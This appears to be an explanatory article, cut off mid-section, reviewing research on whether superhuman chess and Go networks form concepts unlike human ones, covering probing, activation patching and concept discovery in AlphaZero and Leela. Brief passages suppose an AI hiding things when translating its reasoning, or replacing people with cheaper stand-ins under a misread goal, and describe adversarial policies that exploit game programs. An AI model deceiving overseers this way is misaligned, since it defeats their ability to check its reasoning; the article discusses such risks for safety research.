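# Do superhuman game and science AIs think in different concepts from ours? The evidence so far

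## What it means for an AI to have different concepts, and how that can be tested

People who study a subject sort it into categories and reason with those instead of the raw details. A doctor sorts complaints into diseases, and a chess player sorts positions into attacks, weak squares and lost endgames. A neural network that learns the same subject usually forms categories too, but ordinary training methods do not require them to match the human ones. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, use the word *ontology* for the set of concepts an agent uses to represent its subject or the world. Several AI systems already outperform every person in one narrow field, such as chess, Go or predicting the shapes of proteins. They offer early evidence on whether an AI that surpasses people also stops sharing their concepts, well before any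 AI reaches *general superhuman capability*, meaning ability above the best people across most intellectual work.

A packer beside the belt of a fruit-sorting machine uses concepts such as apple, pear, ripe and bruised. The machine's network has learned from millions of photographs, and each of its layers turns a new photograph into a long list of numbers, called *activations*. *Ontology identification* means finding which parts of those activations correspond to the packer's "apple" or "ripe". (Some writers use this term for a different problem, giving an AI an ontology chosen in advance.) *Ontology divergence* is a mismatch between the concepts an AI system uses and those people use for the same subject. For example, the machine's closest match to "apple" might also cover wax apples, which have never come down the belt.

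### Why a mismatch matters

People state goals using their own concepts, but an AI system can interpret those goals only through whatever it has in place of those concepts. If the fruit machine is told to ship as many apples as possible and can choose its suppliers, it may fill every crate with wax apples and record complete success. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on the University of Chicago's existential-risk site, illustrates the problem with a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI with one simple goal. To maximise paperclips, the agent needs a picture of the world that includes them, and the essay expresses doubt that anyone understands what it takes for such a picture to refer to real paperclips.

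The same mistake would be more serious if the concept were "human". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth (2024) describes an AI that wants to keep humans around but has its own conception of what a human is. It would replace people with something that fits its conception but not ours and takes fewer resources to maintain. Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, uses the example to explain the pessimism of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of AI catastrophe and calls AI thought alien "on a staggering scale". In the extreme version, human concepts have no faithful translation into the AI's concepts. In the milder version, which Wentworth thinks is closer to the real worry, a translation exists but is so long that instilling it would take very high precision. He gives Yudkowsky about a 10 to 20 percent chance of being basically right about this.

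An AI that reasons in unfamiliar concepts would have to translate its reasoning into ours before it could explain it. The translation could go wrong even if the AI were honest, and a dishonest AI could use it to hide something. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* compares the problem to that of a physicist carried back to the year 500 with a bag of electronics, who could be perfectly honest and still fail to explain how any of it works.

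### Two expectations about stronger systems

The best-known picture of how an AI's concepts might change with ability comes from Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). At the time, Olah led a team at OpenAI that worked on interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. The picture is a curve that plots how easy a model is to interpret against how strong it is. The curve starts high, with simple models such as linear regression, whose few coefficients anyone can read. It falls for middling networks, which lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. It rises again as networks approach human performance. For example, Olah had found InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet of 2012. Somewhere past human level the curve falls a second time, as models move to concepts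 that are "still crisp but now quite alien".

Hubinger labelled the post as his own interpretation of Olah's views, but Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views". When a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, would sit on the curve, Olah said he could only speculate. He thought it must have abstractions that human Go players lack, and hoped that people could grasp them with effort. He pictured the second drop as a slope, where concepts are extremely useful to anyone who absorbs them but take more and more work to absorb.

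Olah later wrote, in a comment under *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* (2022), that he had made the graph for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition, and that people should not take it "too seriously". He still saw some pattern behind it. A network that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard with one, and larger image networks then gradually become clearer. But he called these observations unsystematic and listed other explanations for them. Weak networks may overfit (memorise their examples), or they may pack more features into the same neurons, which researchers call superposition. The pattern may also be peculiar to vision. In an exchange reproduced in the post, Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, objected that very small language models are *easier* to interpret than large ones, the reverse of what Olah had found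 with images.

All of this evidence concerns the left and middle of the curve and comes from systems that had not passed human level, so the second drop was a guess when Olah drew it. The vertical axis also measures how well people can read a network, which is slightly different from how strange its concepts are. Hubinger suspected that the drop would shrink or vanish if the reader were a human with strong AI assistance. And because "strength" is a single axis, a program that can only play Go and a system that surpasses people at everything might land in the same place, though it is far from clear that they should be grouped together.

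The rival expectation is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the conjecture that many kinds of agent studying the same world will arrive at roughly the same concepts, or abstractions, and that these are mostly the ones humans already use. John Wentworth set it out in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on the AXRP podcast. In his account, these abstractions come from the small share of information about any part of the world that still matters far away from it. For example, a water bottle contains an astronomical number of particles, but someone across the room needs only the six or so numbers that give its position and orientation.

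Wentworth's favourite evidence is that babies can learn a word like "apple" from one or two examples. By his rough count, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to divide one-megabyte pictures into apples and everything else, and finding the right one by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures. So babies must already have a short list of candidate concepts before they hear the word. This is a strong argument that humans share such a list, but it doesn't show whether an artificial network would have the same one, since all the babies have human brains.

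Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem that supports part of the conjecture. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observations X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different hidden variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. Each hidden variable must account for everything the observations have in common, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value. Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses, exactly when she could also work out her variable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can work out the temperature from either of two well-separated chunks of the gas, and once you know it, learning about the molecules in one chunk doesn't help you predict those in the other.

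The proof is short. If Alice can compute her variable from either observation alone, it is information that the two observations share. All shared information passes through Bob's variable, so his variable contains hers. For the converse, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, because each accounts for the overlap. Alice's guarantee must hold for both choices, so her variable must be computable from each observation alone. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

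However, a variable with both properties does not always exist. In the exact case, it exists only if some quantity can be determined from either observation alone and, once known, leaves the two observations independent. The theorem also assumes that the agents already agree in their predictions. A program that beats every human at Go predicts who is winning better than any human does, at least in some positions, so the theorem does not apply to those positions.

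*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that two learners will converge on the same concepts only if they have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, a condition that leaves the hypothesis with little content. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue". Systems with the same senses can also form different concepts if their goals differ. In a toy game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares, the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" are useful to a player that scores for a black top half and a white bottom half, but not to one that scores for a white rim around a black centre. A defender of the hypothesis replied under the post that convergence needs fairly general capabilities. Humans cannot see infrared or radio waves, but they formed concepts of them once they became capable enough. On this view, a narrow or weak agent will typically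 use only a subset of the natural concepts. That makes the hypothesis harder to refute with board games, so a Go program's failures are limited evidence against it.

Neither expectation has to hold for every concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that concepts of visible things such as dogs and tables will probably stay the same, because there may be no better way to identify dogs than by the features people already use. It predicts that concepts in physics and mathematics will drift, as they have among humans since the ancient Greeks, and it puts chess concepts in a separate class because they exist only because someone invented the game. Yudkowsky made a related distinction in his reply to Wentworth. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but he expects a worse match for concepts about what one can do, and the worst for concepts that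 depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand". Chess and Go concepts are largely about what one can do, since a threat is a threat to make some move. On his ordering, they should diverge more than the concepts of natural science.

### Added, reweighted and approximate concepts

"Different concepts" covers at least three situations, with different consequences. An *added concept* is a useful one that the AI has and people lack. The fruit machine might respond to a faint pattern of dimples that predicts rot within three days and that no packer has noticed. A *reweighted concept* is one that both share but apply in different situations or rank differently in importance. For example, packer and machine may both register bruises, but the machine treats a bruise by the stem as serious and one on the side as trivial. An *approximate concept* is an AI's stand-in for a human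 concept that agrees with it in ordinary cases but fails in rare ones, like the "apple" concept that includes wax apples.

The main risk with added concepts is that people cannot understand what a system knows. The packer's instructions about apples still mean what they meant, but the packer cannot follow why the machine rejects fruit that looks sound. With approximate concepts, the instructions may not mean to the machine what the packer intended, and nothing looks wrong until a rare case arises.

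We need an outside standard to tell a reweighted concept from an approximate one. If the packer and the machine disagree about a bruise, one of them may be wrong, and we have to wait to see which apples rot. In games, the rules often supply the standard. The rules of Go determine whether a set of stones is captured, so a program that misjudges a capture has made an error. A bishop's value in a given chess position isn't set by the rules, but an unusual valuation that keeps winning games is probably an improvement.

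A fourth situation looks from outside like a difference in concepts but involves none. A machine that applied the packer's criteria to a thousand apples a minute would outperform the packer by speed alone. Chess has a purer example in endgame tablebases, computed lists that give the correct result for every position with seven pieces or fewer. A tablebase plays those positions perfectly by looking them up, and it would be odd to say it has any concept of a good position. So superhuman results do not prove that a machine uses unfamiliar concepts. If a grandmaster misses a winning move but understands it after seeing the next eight moves, the program had only calculated further. It would be better evidence of different concepts if the grandmaster followed the whole line and still could not see why the final position was good.

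### How an AlphaZero-style program works

The game programs discussed below keep much of the calculation separate from the judgement. DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017 as a single method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its central neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, which indicates the moves worth considering, and an estimate of the chance of winning.

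Around the network sits a *tree search*, which looks ahead through possible continuations before moving. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average winning chance found so far after that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. The formula favours moves that have turned out well and moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. When the program reaches a new position, it runs the network to get its two outputs and updates the averages along the path, which completes one *visit*. After a fixed number of visits, 800 per move in AlphaZero's training, it chooses a move based on how often it visited each one.

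The program trains by *self-play*, learning only from games against itself. After each batch of games, the network is adjusted so that its move probabilities are closer to the search's choices and its estimated winning chances are closer to the games' results. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats. Training uses no human games, so any human concepts found in the network must have come from the game itself.

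Researchers can control how much the program calculates by changing the number of visits. With a single visit, the program plays the network's first choice, which shows how strong the network's judgement is with almost no calculation. Some calculation may remain, because a deep network may look ahead a little inside its own layers. Researchers measure strength in *Elo*, a rating scale on which a player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game. A lead of 200 points means about 76 percent, and 400 points about 91 percent.

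### Three ways to test for different concepts

Researchers use *probing* to look for known human concepts inside a network. They collect thousands of positions, label each one for a concept such as "the king is in check", and record the network's activations on each. They then train a *linear probe*, a simple model that multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results, to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on positions it has not seen, the network carries information about the concept in an easily readable form. The probe's weights give a *concept vector*, a direction in the space of activations that is taken to stand for the concept. Careful researchers repeat the test on an untrained network, or on the board position alone, to check that the probe is not computing the concept itself.

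A probe can find only concepts that someone thought to label, so it will never find an added concept. It can also find a concept that the network represents but doesn't use when it picks a move. Nor does a good score show that the label is right. Olah gives the example of a neuron that seems to detect golden retrievers but turns out to detect floppy ears, which several breeds have. He had a similar problem in the early days of the AI company Anthropic, when he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic. He found clear patterns at once, but his explanation failed on the full range of text because the components he had identified had other functions, which were often their main ones. An approximate concept will pass a probe in the same way if the test positions are all ordinary.

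Teaching is a more natural test for added concepts. Researchers pick out something the program seems to know, show people examples of it, and check whether they then do better on new positions than before. Improvement is fairly good evidence that the program had something people lacked and could use, provided that a comparison group rules out the effect of practice alone. Failure is much harder to interpret, because the concept may be beyond people, the examples may have been poor, or the researchers may have extracted noise. The test is therefore better at detecting concepts at the near end of Olah's slope, which people can still learn with reasonable effort.

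It also matters whether people learn from a program's moves or from its internals, because someone who copies the moves may play better without understanding the concept behind them. In a review of Hubinger's post about a year after it appeared, Filan observed that Go players had learned a good deal from the programs' moves and estimates of winning chances, but he knew of no new Go knowledge that anyone had gained by looking at the networks' internals.

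Researchers can find approximate concepts by attacking the system. They search for positions where the program's stand-in gives a different answer from the human concept, rather than sampling ordinary ones. They often train an *adversarial policy*, a player that learns only to exploit one opponent's weaknesses and may play badly against everyone else. If it wins reliably, researchers know that something is wrong with the program, and often roughly where. They still don't know what the program has in place of the human concept, and the fault may lie in the search, which might have caught the error with more visits. Repeating the attack at several visit counts helps to check this. An attack that finds nothing is weak evidence that the program is sound, because another attack may find a flaw elsewhere.

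## Looking for human chess concepts inside chess networks

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used thousands of linear probes to search for human concepts in AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game. The team, mostly from DeepMind and Google, included Vladimir Kramnik, the world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. They studied the network without the tree search that normally guides AlphaZero's play.

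### How the probes worked

McGrath and colleagues treated a concept as a rule that turns a position into a number. For "the player to move has both bishops", the number is 1 if true and 0 if false. Other concepts take a range of values, and many of these came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. It scores a position by combining formulas its programmers wrote for material (the total value of each side's pieces), king safety, mobility, space and threats. The researchers also wrote 116 concepts of their own, such as whether the player to move can capture the enemy queen.

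They chose 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, a database of human games. After removing duplicate positions, they sampled up to 100,000 to train each probe and another 30,000 to test it. AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, and its training lasted a million steps, each of which adjusted the network using 4,096 positions. They trained a separate probe for every concept at every layer, and repeated this on copies of the network saved at many points in its training.

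For numerical concepts, training a probe means looking for the weights w and the constant b that minimise

average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

where z stands for the layer's activations, c is the concept's true value and λ is a fixed number. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, so that the probe relies on few activations. The researchers scored these probes by r², the share of the variation between positions that the probe accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled the share of correct answers so that guessing scores 0.

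As controls, the researchers also trained probes on the board and on the untrained network. A concept counts as learned only if its score in the trained network is well above both control scores.

### Which human concepts the probes found

For many concepts, probe accuracy stayed low at every layer until about training step 32,000. In later copies of the network, it rose quickly over the first layers and levelled off at about layer 10. The most accurate probe for Stockfish's total score was at layer 10 after the full million steps. McGrath and colleagues describe the accuracy for many concepts as high but not perfect, so a weighted sum of AlphaZero's activations can closely approximate handwritten formulas.

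A network may carry a concept without using it, so McGrath and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They tried to predict AlphaZero's own estimate of the result, v, from human concepts c₁, c₂ and so on:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function keeps the answer between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). When the only inputs were the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights settled after about 128,000 training steps near the values beginners learn, about three pawns for a knight and nine for a queen. When the inputs were Stockfish's broader concepts, material and space had a detectable weight by step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility had no detectable weight until after step 8,000, and they became important from about step 32,000, when the probes also began to find them.

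This is still only a correlation, since the researchers did not alter a concept inside the network to see whether v changed. But it is fairly good evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction, described in the previous section, that AIs' concepts about what one can do will match ours less well than their concepts of natural science. Mobility and threats are concepts about what a player can do, and a program that taught itself chess arrived at something close to them. It is harder to tell how close, because the test positions all came from human games, where an approximate concept could score just as well.

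Some concepts became harder to read in later layers or later in training. Probes could read imbalance, Stockfish's correction for particular combinations of pieces, from early layers but not from the last one. The weight of imbalance in predicting v also fell back to about zero. After step 100,000, material became harder to read from the later layers. Stockfish's threats score became easier to read as AlphaZero improved, then harder as it improved further.

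The history of the threats score looks a little like the second drop in Olah's curve, where stronger networks stop using human concepts. But Stockfish's score is a programmer's rough formula, and AlphaZero may have moved away from that formula while still using the concept of a threat. The researchers also probed for a threat that the rules of chess define exactly: whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move. Accuracy for that concept kept rising through the network's layers.

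The largest errors of the total-score probe have a similarly mundane explanation. In 12 of the most extreme cases, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network has to account for the capture because its search may stop halfway through the exchange. Stockfish's formula doesn't have to, because Stockfish keeps searching until the exchange is over. The scores could therefore differ even if both programs give a queen the same value.

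The main gap is in the second half of the network. McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation to break the activations into recurring patterns without naming any concepts first, and they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Since their probe results had mostly levelled off by layer 10, they concluded that the later layers either select a move or compute something outside their list of concepts, and only the second would be ontology divergence.

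### AlphaZero's openings and human history

The paper also compares how AlphaZero's and human players' opening moves changed over time. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, nearly everyone playing White began by advancing the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, top players varied their first moves about as much as if they picked evenly among three or four (the entropy rose from 0.33 to 1.87 bits). AlphaZero instead narrowed its choices, from all 20 legal first moves being equally likely at the start of training to the equivalent of about seven equally likely moves (2.86 bits) after a million steps.

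McGrath and colleagues do not know why the paths differ. The records alone could explain much of the difference, because the human one mostly contains games by fairly expert players, who already knew not to open at random, while AlphaZero's includes its games as a beginner.

AlphaZero's opening preferences also varied from one training run to another. In the Ruy Lopez, Black's two main replies on the third move are to advance the rook's pawn or to play the Berlin defence, and many experts rate them as equally good. In four runs that differed only in their random starting point, AlphaZero gave the Berlin defence probabilities of 92.8, 88.9, 7.7 and 5.5 percent. In the last two runs, it gave the pawn move 85.8 and 89.2 percent. Since runs of the same program can differ this much, an unusual preference for an opening is weak evidence of different concepts.

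Before seeing the paper's other results, Kramnik assessed games between versions of AlphaZero from early in a single training run. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000, which he attributed to evaluating material better. The version from step 64,000 beat its predecessor with 79 wins, 20 draws and one loss, and he thought this was mainly because it evaluated king safety better in unbalanced positions. By step 128,000, the program was much better at predicting which attacks would succeed. This order agrees with the probe results, which makes both more credible. But experts naturally describe play in the vocabulary they have, so Kramnik's account could not have revealed a concept that has no name. It also covers only the first eighth of the training run.

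### Do deeper layers become alien?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network and drew a much bolder conclusion about late layers. The network is a transformer, which splits its input into pieces called tokens and moves information between them through units called attention heads. Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind built it with 270 million parameters and 18 layers and trained it on Stockfish's evaluations. It plays at about 2750 Elo, grandmaster strength, without search.

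Lomasov and colleagues probed it for six concepts: open files and diagonals, knight outposts (advanced squares from which enemy pawns cannot drive a knight away), kingside pawn advances, queenside pawn advances, control of the centre, and pawn play in the centre. Their standard positions came from a collection of 1,500 that experts had labelled by concept. They also assembled 240 positions, 40 for each concept, from high-level games of Chess960, a variant that makes memorised openings useless by shuffling the pieces behind the pawns at the start. Players rated above 2200 annotated these positions.

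They used three kinds of probe. The first fits a concept vector, using as few activations as possible, so that positions with the concept score higher along it than positions without it. The second, logistic regression, outputs the probability that the concept is present. Both use the activations of a single token, while the third, a small neural network, uses those of all 79 tokens.

Accuracy was mostly 70 to 85 percent in layers 2 to 5 and only 50 to 65 percent by layer 15, where 50 percent is what guessing would achieve. The decline appeared with all three probes, though the neural one was less accurate throughout. A caption in the paper sums up the interpretation: "early layers think like humans, late layers think like aliens". The results for knight outposts, using the concept-vector probe, are typical of the larger drops on Chess960:

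| Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on both | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83.6% | 72.4% | 82.2% | 72.5% |

According to the abstract, the drop on Chess960 is 10 to 20 percent. In the full results, the drops range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all six concepts and three probes.

The decline with depth is probably real, but "alien" concepts are a poor explanation for it. The two better probes read only the last token, where the network computes its evaluation of a move. Near the output, the activations there have to encode that evaluation, and nothing in training rewards them for also describing the board. The fruit-sorting machine from the previous section might likewise represent "bruised" in its middle layers and keep only "reject" at the end. In AlphaZero, material becomes harder to read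 in the late layers, even though it strongly predicts the network's estimate of the result. The neural probe could in principle have found the concepts at other tokens, but its best result on standard chess was 67 percent, too weak to show whether they were there.

The probes could also have failed because of their own limitations. Lomasov and colleagues fitted weights for 1,024 activations using at most 1,500 standard positions, while McGrath and colleagues used up to 100,000 positions per probe. Lomasov and colleagues also report no comparison with an untrained network, so the early layers may score well partly because the concepts are easy to read off the board. And a linear probe misses a concept that the network stores in a more complicated form. Layer 15 may still contain unfamiliar concepts, but a low score there doesn't show that it does.

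Another problem with the Chess960 comparison is that the network plays Chess960 at close to amateur level. We wouldn't conclude that an amateur has alien concepts because they overlooked an outpost in a strange position. Lomasov and colleagues argue that the network memorised familiar configurations instead of learning principles, which may well be partly true. If so, the network has an approximate concept of an outpost that is reliable only in ordinary chess, not a superior one that people cannot follow. The probe may also be at fault, because a probe fitted to standard positions can pick up regularities that hold only in those positions. Training the probe on Chess960 alone does not separate these explanations, since 40 examples of a concept are very few.

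This network plays no better than the best people. If the "alien" interpretation were right, networks' concepts would start to diverge from ours before the networks became superhuman, contrary to Olah's curve.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

The best evidence about what late layers do comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design and is the strongest one built around a neural network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether Leela's network judges positions purely by their appearance or works out future moves within its layers. The version studied is a transformer with 15 layers and one token for each of the 64 squares. Without search, it is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

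They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a smaller version of it does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the first move should depend on information about the third. That information might be stored at h4, a square not involved in the first move.

To test this, they used *activation patching*. They ran the network on a puzzle and again on a slightly altered board where the solution no longer works. Then they copied the activations of one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run and measured how far the probability of the correct move fell. At layer 10, copying the square where the third move lands reduced the log-odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1−p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent.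 Copying the most influential unrelated square in each puzzle reduced the log-odds by 0.55 on average.

They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. An attention head assigns a weight to every pair of squares, 4,096 in all, and setting just one of these to zero cut the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect. Among the network's 360 heads, the researchers also identified 22 that follow the moves of knights, 27 that follow bishops and 29 that follow rooks. When they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information about what it could do after the third move, the log-odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles they tested.

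Finally, a simple probe predicted the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on an untrained copy of the network. Together, the results are strong evidence that layers 10 to 12 contain a kind of look-ahead every chess player knows, as in "if I go here, he must take, and then I have mate." These layers come after the depth at which AlphaZero's probe results level off. Probing only for board concepts such as outposts and king safety would have missed this process.

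Jenner and colleagues' finding is limited to difficult puzzles, most of which involve a sacrifice, and the effects were weaker when Black's reply landed on a different square from White's first move. They also followed a single line of play, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that it does. In 609 puzzles with two promising continuations, altering the squares that mattered to one often made the network switch to the other. He also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, though the probe's accuracy there was low.

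One of Cruz's results is relevant to the fading concepts. His probes decoded future moves more accurately at deeper layers, but accuracy fell sharply at the last layer. He attributes the drop to the network having to output only the next move. So a probe's accuracy can fall sharply near the output even for information that the network has computed and people understand.

Lomasov and colleagues probed a network from Ruoss and colleagues. Jenner and colleagues note that this network is similar in architecture and strength to the one they studied, and suggest that it may also look ahead in its later layers.

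### Familiar mistakes in the last layers

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) took the activations at each layer of the same version of Leela and fed them straight into the part of the network that outputs moves, skipping the remaining layers. Playing strength was 993 Elo at layer 5, 1,117 at layer 11, and 2,268 for the full network. So most of the strength comes from the last few layers, where Lomasov and colleagues found human concepts hardest to read.

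The network's preferences at successive layers were recognisable. In one puzzle, they changed in an order that a chess teacher might see in a pupil over several years. The layers closest to the input favoured queen moves and then greedy captures. By layer 9 the network favoured checks, at layer 12 a quiet rook move, and at the end the correct knight sacrifice.

In thousands of other puzzles, the network had the right answer in a middle layer and then dropped it. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such cases, 87 percent of which involve a sacrifice. In 68 percent, the network ended up choosing a quiet move instead. To find out why, they calculated how much each layer's preferences would change a given Stockfish concept c on average:

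Δc = sum over legal moves of (probability of the move) × (c after the move − c before it)

Early and middle layers gave more weight to threats and attacks on the enemy king, while late layers gave more weight to the safety of the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats. Adjusting the activations at layer 13 to reduce the emphasis on the opponent's threats led the network to solve 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of adjustment raised the success rate from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, while adjustments in random directions had much less effect.

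This looks like a reweighted concept. Chess players also value safety, but the network overvalues it in these positions, and checkmate provides an independent standard for judging the network wrong. Leela's own training would also have corrected the error, because the search that generates its training targets put an average of 93 percent of its visits on the right move when Sandmann and colleagues ran it. The description in terms of safety is less certain than the error itself. Adjusting other Stockfish concepts also improved the results, though less consistently, and the researchers expect the network to have features that do not correspond exactly to any of these concepts.

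### Features without labels

Researchers can also break a network's activations into components first and try to name them afterwards. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, did this for a newer Leela network. They trained replacements for its layers that reproduce each layer's output with only a few components, called *features*, active at a time. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to the same kind of situation. There were two types of feature, which averaged 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons.

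Many features in the late layers had clear meanings. One in layer 14 marks the square where the network's preferred move will land, and was right 99 percent of the time when active. Others in that layer indicate that the position is very good or very bad. The features with the most influence on a move also became concentrated on its starting and landing squares towards the end of the network. Some of this concentration is inevitable because Leela calculates each move's score from those two squares, but it is still direct evidence that late layers prepare the output.

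Lin and colleagues also tested whether the network uses a feature. In one position, White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, and the network gave this move a probability of 28.8 percent. They copied a feature that marks squares defended by an enemy rook onto h7, as if a rook guarded the pawn, and the probability fell to 9.3 percent. Removing White's own pawn on g2 raised the probability to 91.7 percent, even though that pawn plays no part in the checkmate. Lin and colleagues attribute the low initial probability to too much weight on defence, in line with what Sandmann and colleagues found, though this is a single position.

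They could not interpret every feature. Some may be inherently hard to understand, some may be artefacts of an imperfect substitute, and some may reflect the limits of the people studying them. Maia-3, a network trained to predict human players' moves, helps to show how much the method of examining features matters. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found features in Maia-3 that correspond to forks and pins, and others that made no sense from the positions alone. Some of those became clear once the researchers saw which squares the features were active on.

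Maia-3 also takes a player's rating as an input, so researchers can raise its skill without retraining it. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and measured the effect on its moves at ratings from 700 to 2500. As the rating rose, the average depth of the important heads increased for every type of move he tested, and most of all for knight forks that attack king and queen together. By 2500, two deep heads accounted for 30 percent of the total effect on those forks. One, in layer 5, mostly links a valuable piece to squares from which a knight could attack it along with another piece. The other, in the final layer, does something similar, but Litman found its behaviour harder to explain. Maia-3 imitates people, and every club player knows this fork, so a late component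 that is hard to explain is not by itself a sign of superhuman concepts.

These studies show that a probe can detect a concept without establishing that the network uses it. Probes found imbalance in AlphaZero's early layers, although it played almost no part in the evaluation. Cruz's probes found the opponent's future moves in Leela, but patching gave no clear evidence that the network uses them. Chess is also unusually easy to probe because Stockfish's programmers had already turned concepts such as king safety into formulas. An Alignment Forum post about the AlphaZero study, also called *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, raised the concern that the approach will be hard to extend to fuzzier subjects, where nobody can write such formulas reliably. The main limit of probing is that it cannot find a concept no one has thought to label, so Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025),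 in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack.

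## Extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, had no human labels, so they took their labels from AlphaZero. Whenever its tree search rates one line of play above another, the pair serves as a labelled example, because the higher-rated line should contain more of whatever raised its rating. The researchers turned such pairs into concept vectors, discarded nearly all of the vectors, and tried to teach some of the rest to four of the world's best players.

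"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" uses "new" in a broad sense. It says a machine can surpass people through sheer computing power, through new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, or through knowledge that people don't have. It groups the last two together as "superhuman knowledge," so a reweighted concept would count as a success for its method, just as an added one would.

### Turning AlphaZero's preferences into vectors

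The positions came from AlphaZero's own games. Schut and colleagues kept the ones in which two late versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo apart, which means the stronger one would score about 61 percent against the weaker. The knowledge that separates them must have appeared late in training, so it is unlikely to be something every beginner knows.

The researchers ran the tree search from each position and compared the line AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected. In one published example, Black's king is exposed on the right-hand side of the board, and White's queen and rooks are in place to attack it. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen away from the attack, to c1, to regroup its pieces on the other side. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.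 Here the chosen line starts with the queen move, and a rejected line might start with the capture.

The next step is to find the vector v that minimises

|v₁| + |v₂| + …

while satisfying

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ stands for one layer's activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ for the same layer's activations after t moves of the rejected line. As with the probes in the previous section, minimising the sum keeps most of the weights at zero. (The all-zero vector also satisfies the condition as written, so a working version has to exclude it, for example by requiring a minimum difference.)

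For example, a layer with only three activations might have the values (3, 1, 4) after one move of the chosen line and (2, 4, 5) after two. In the rejected line, the values might be (3, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 3). The first activation is the same in both lines, and the second is lower in the chosen line after one move but higher after two. Only the third is higher in the chosen line both times, so the vector (0, 0, 1) satisfies the conditions and is a candidate for the concept behind the choice.

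For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They skipped pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that split off from the chosen one a few moves later, which adds constraints on v.

Finding a vector that meets the conditions is not much of a discovery by itself, because with enough weights to adjust, some vector will almost always satisfy a modest number of inequalities. One of the layers the researchers used has 16,384 activations, each with its own weight. Many of the vectors will describe only a single position, so the case for new concepts depends on how the researchers then filtered those out.

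### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

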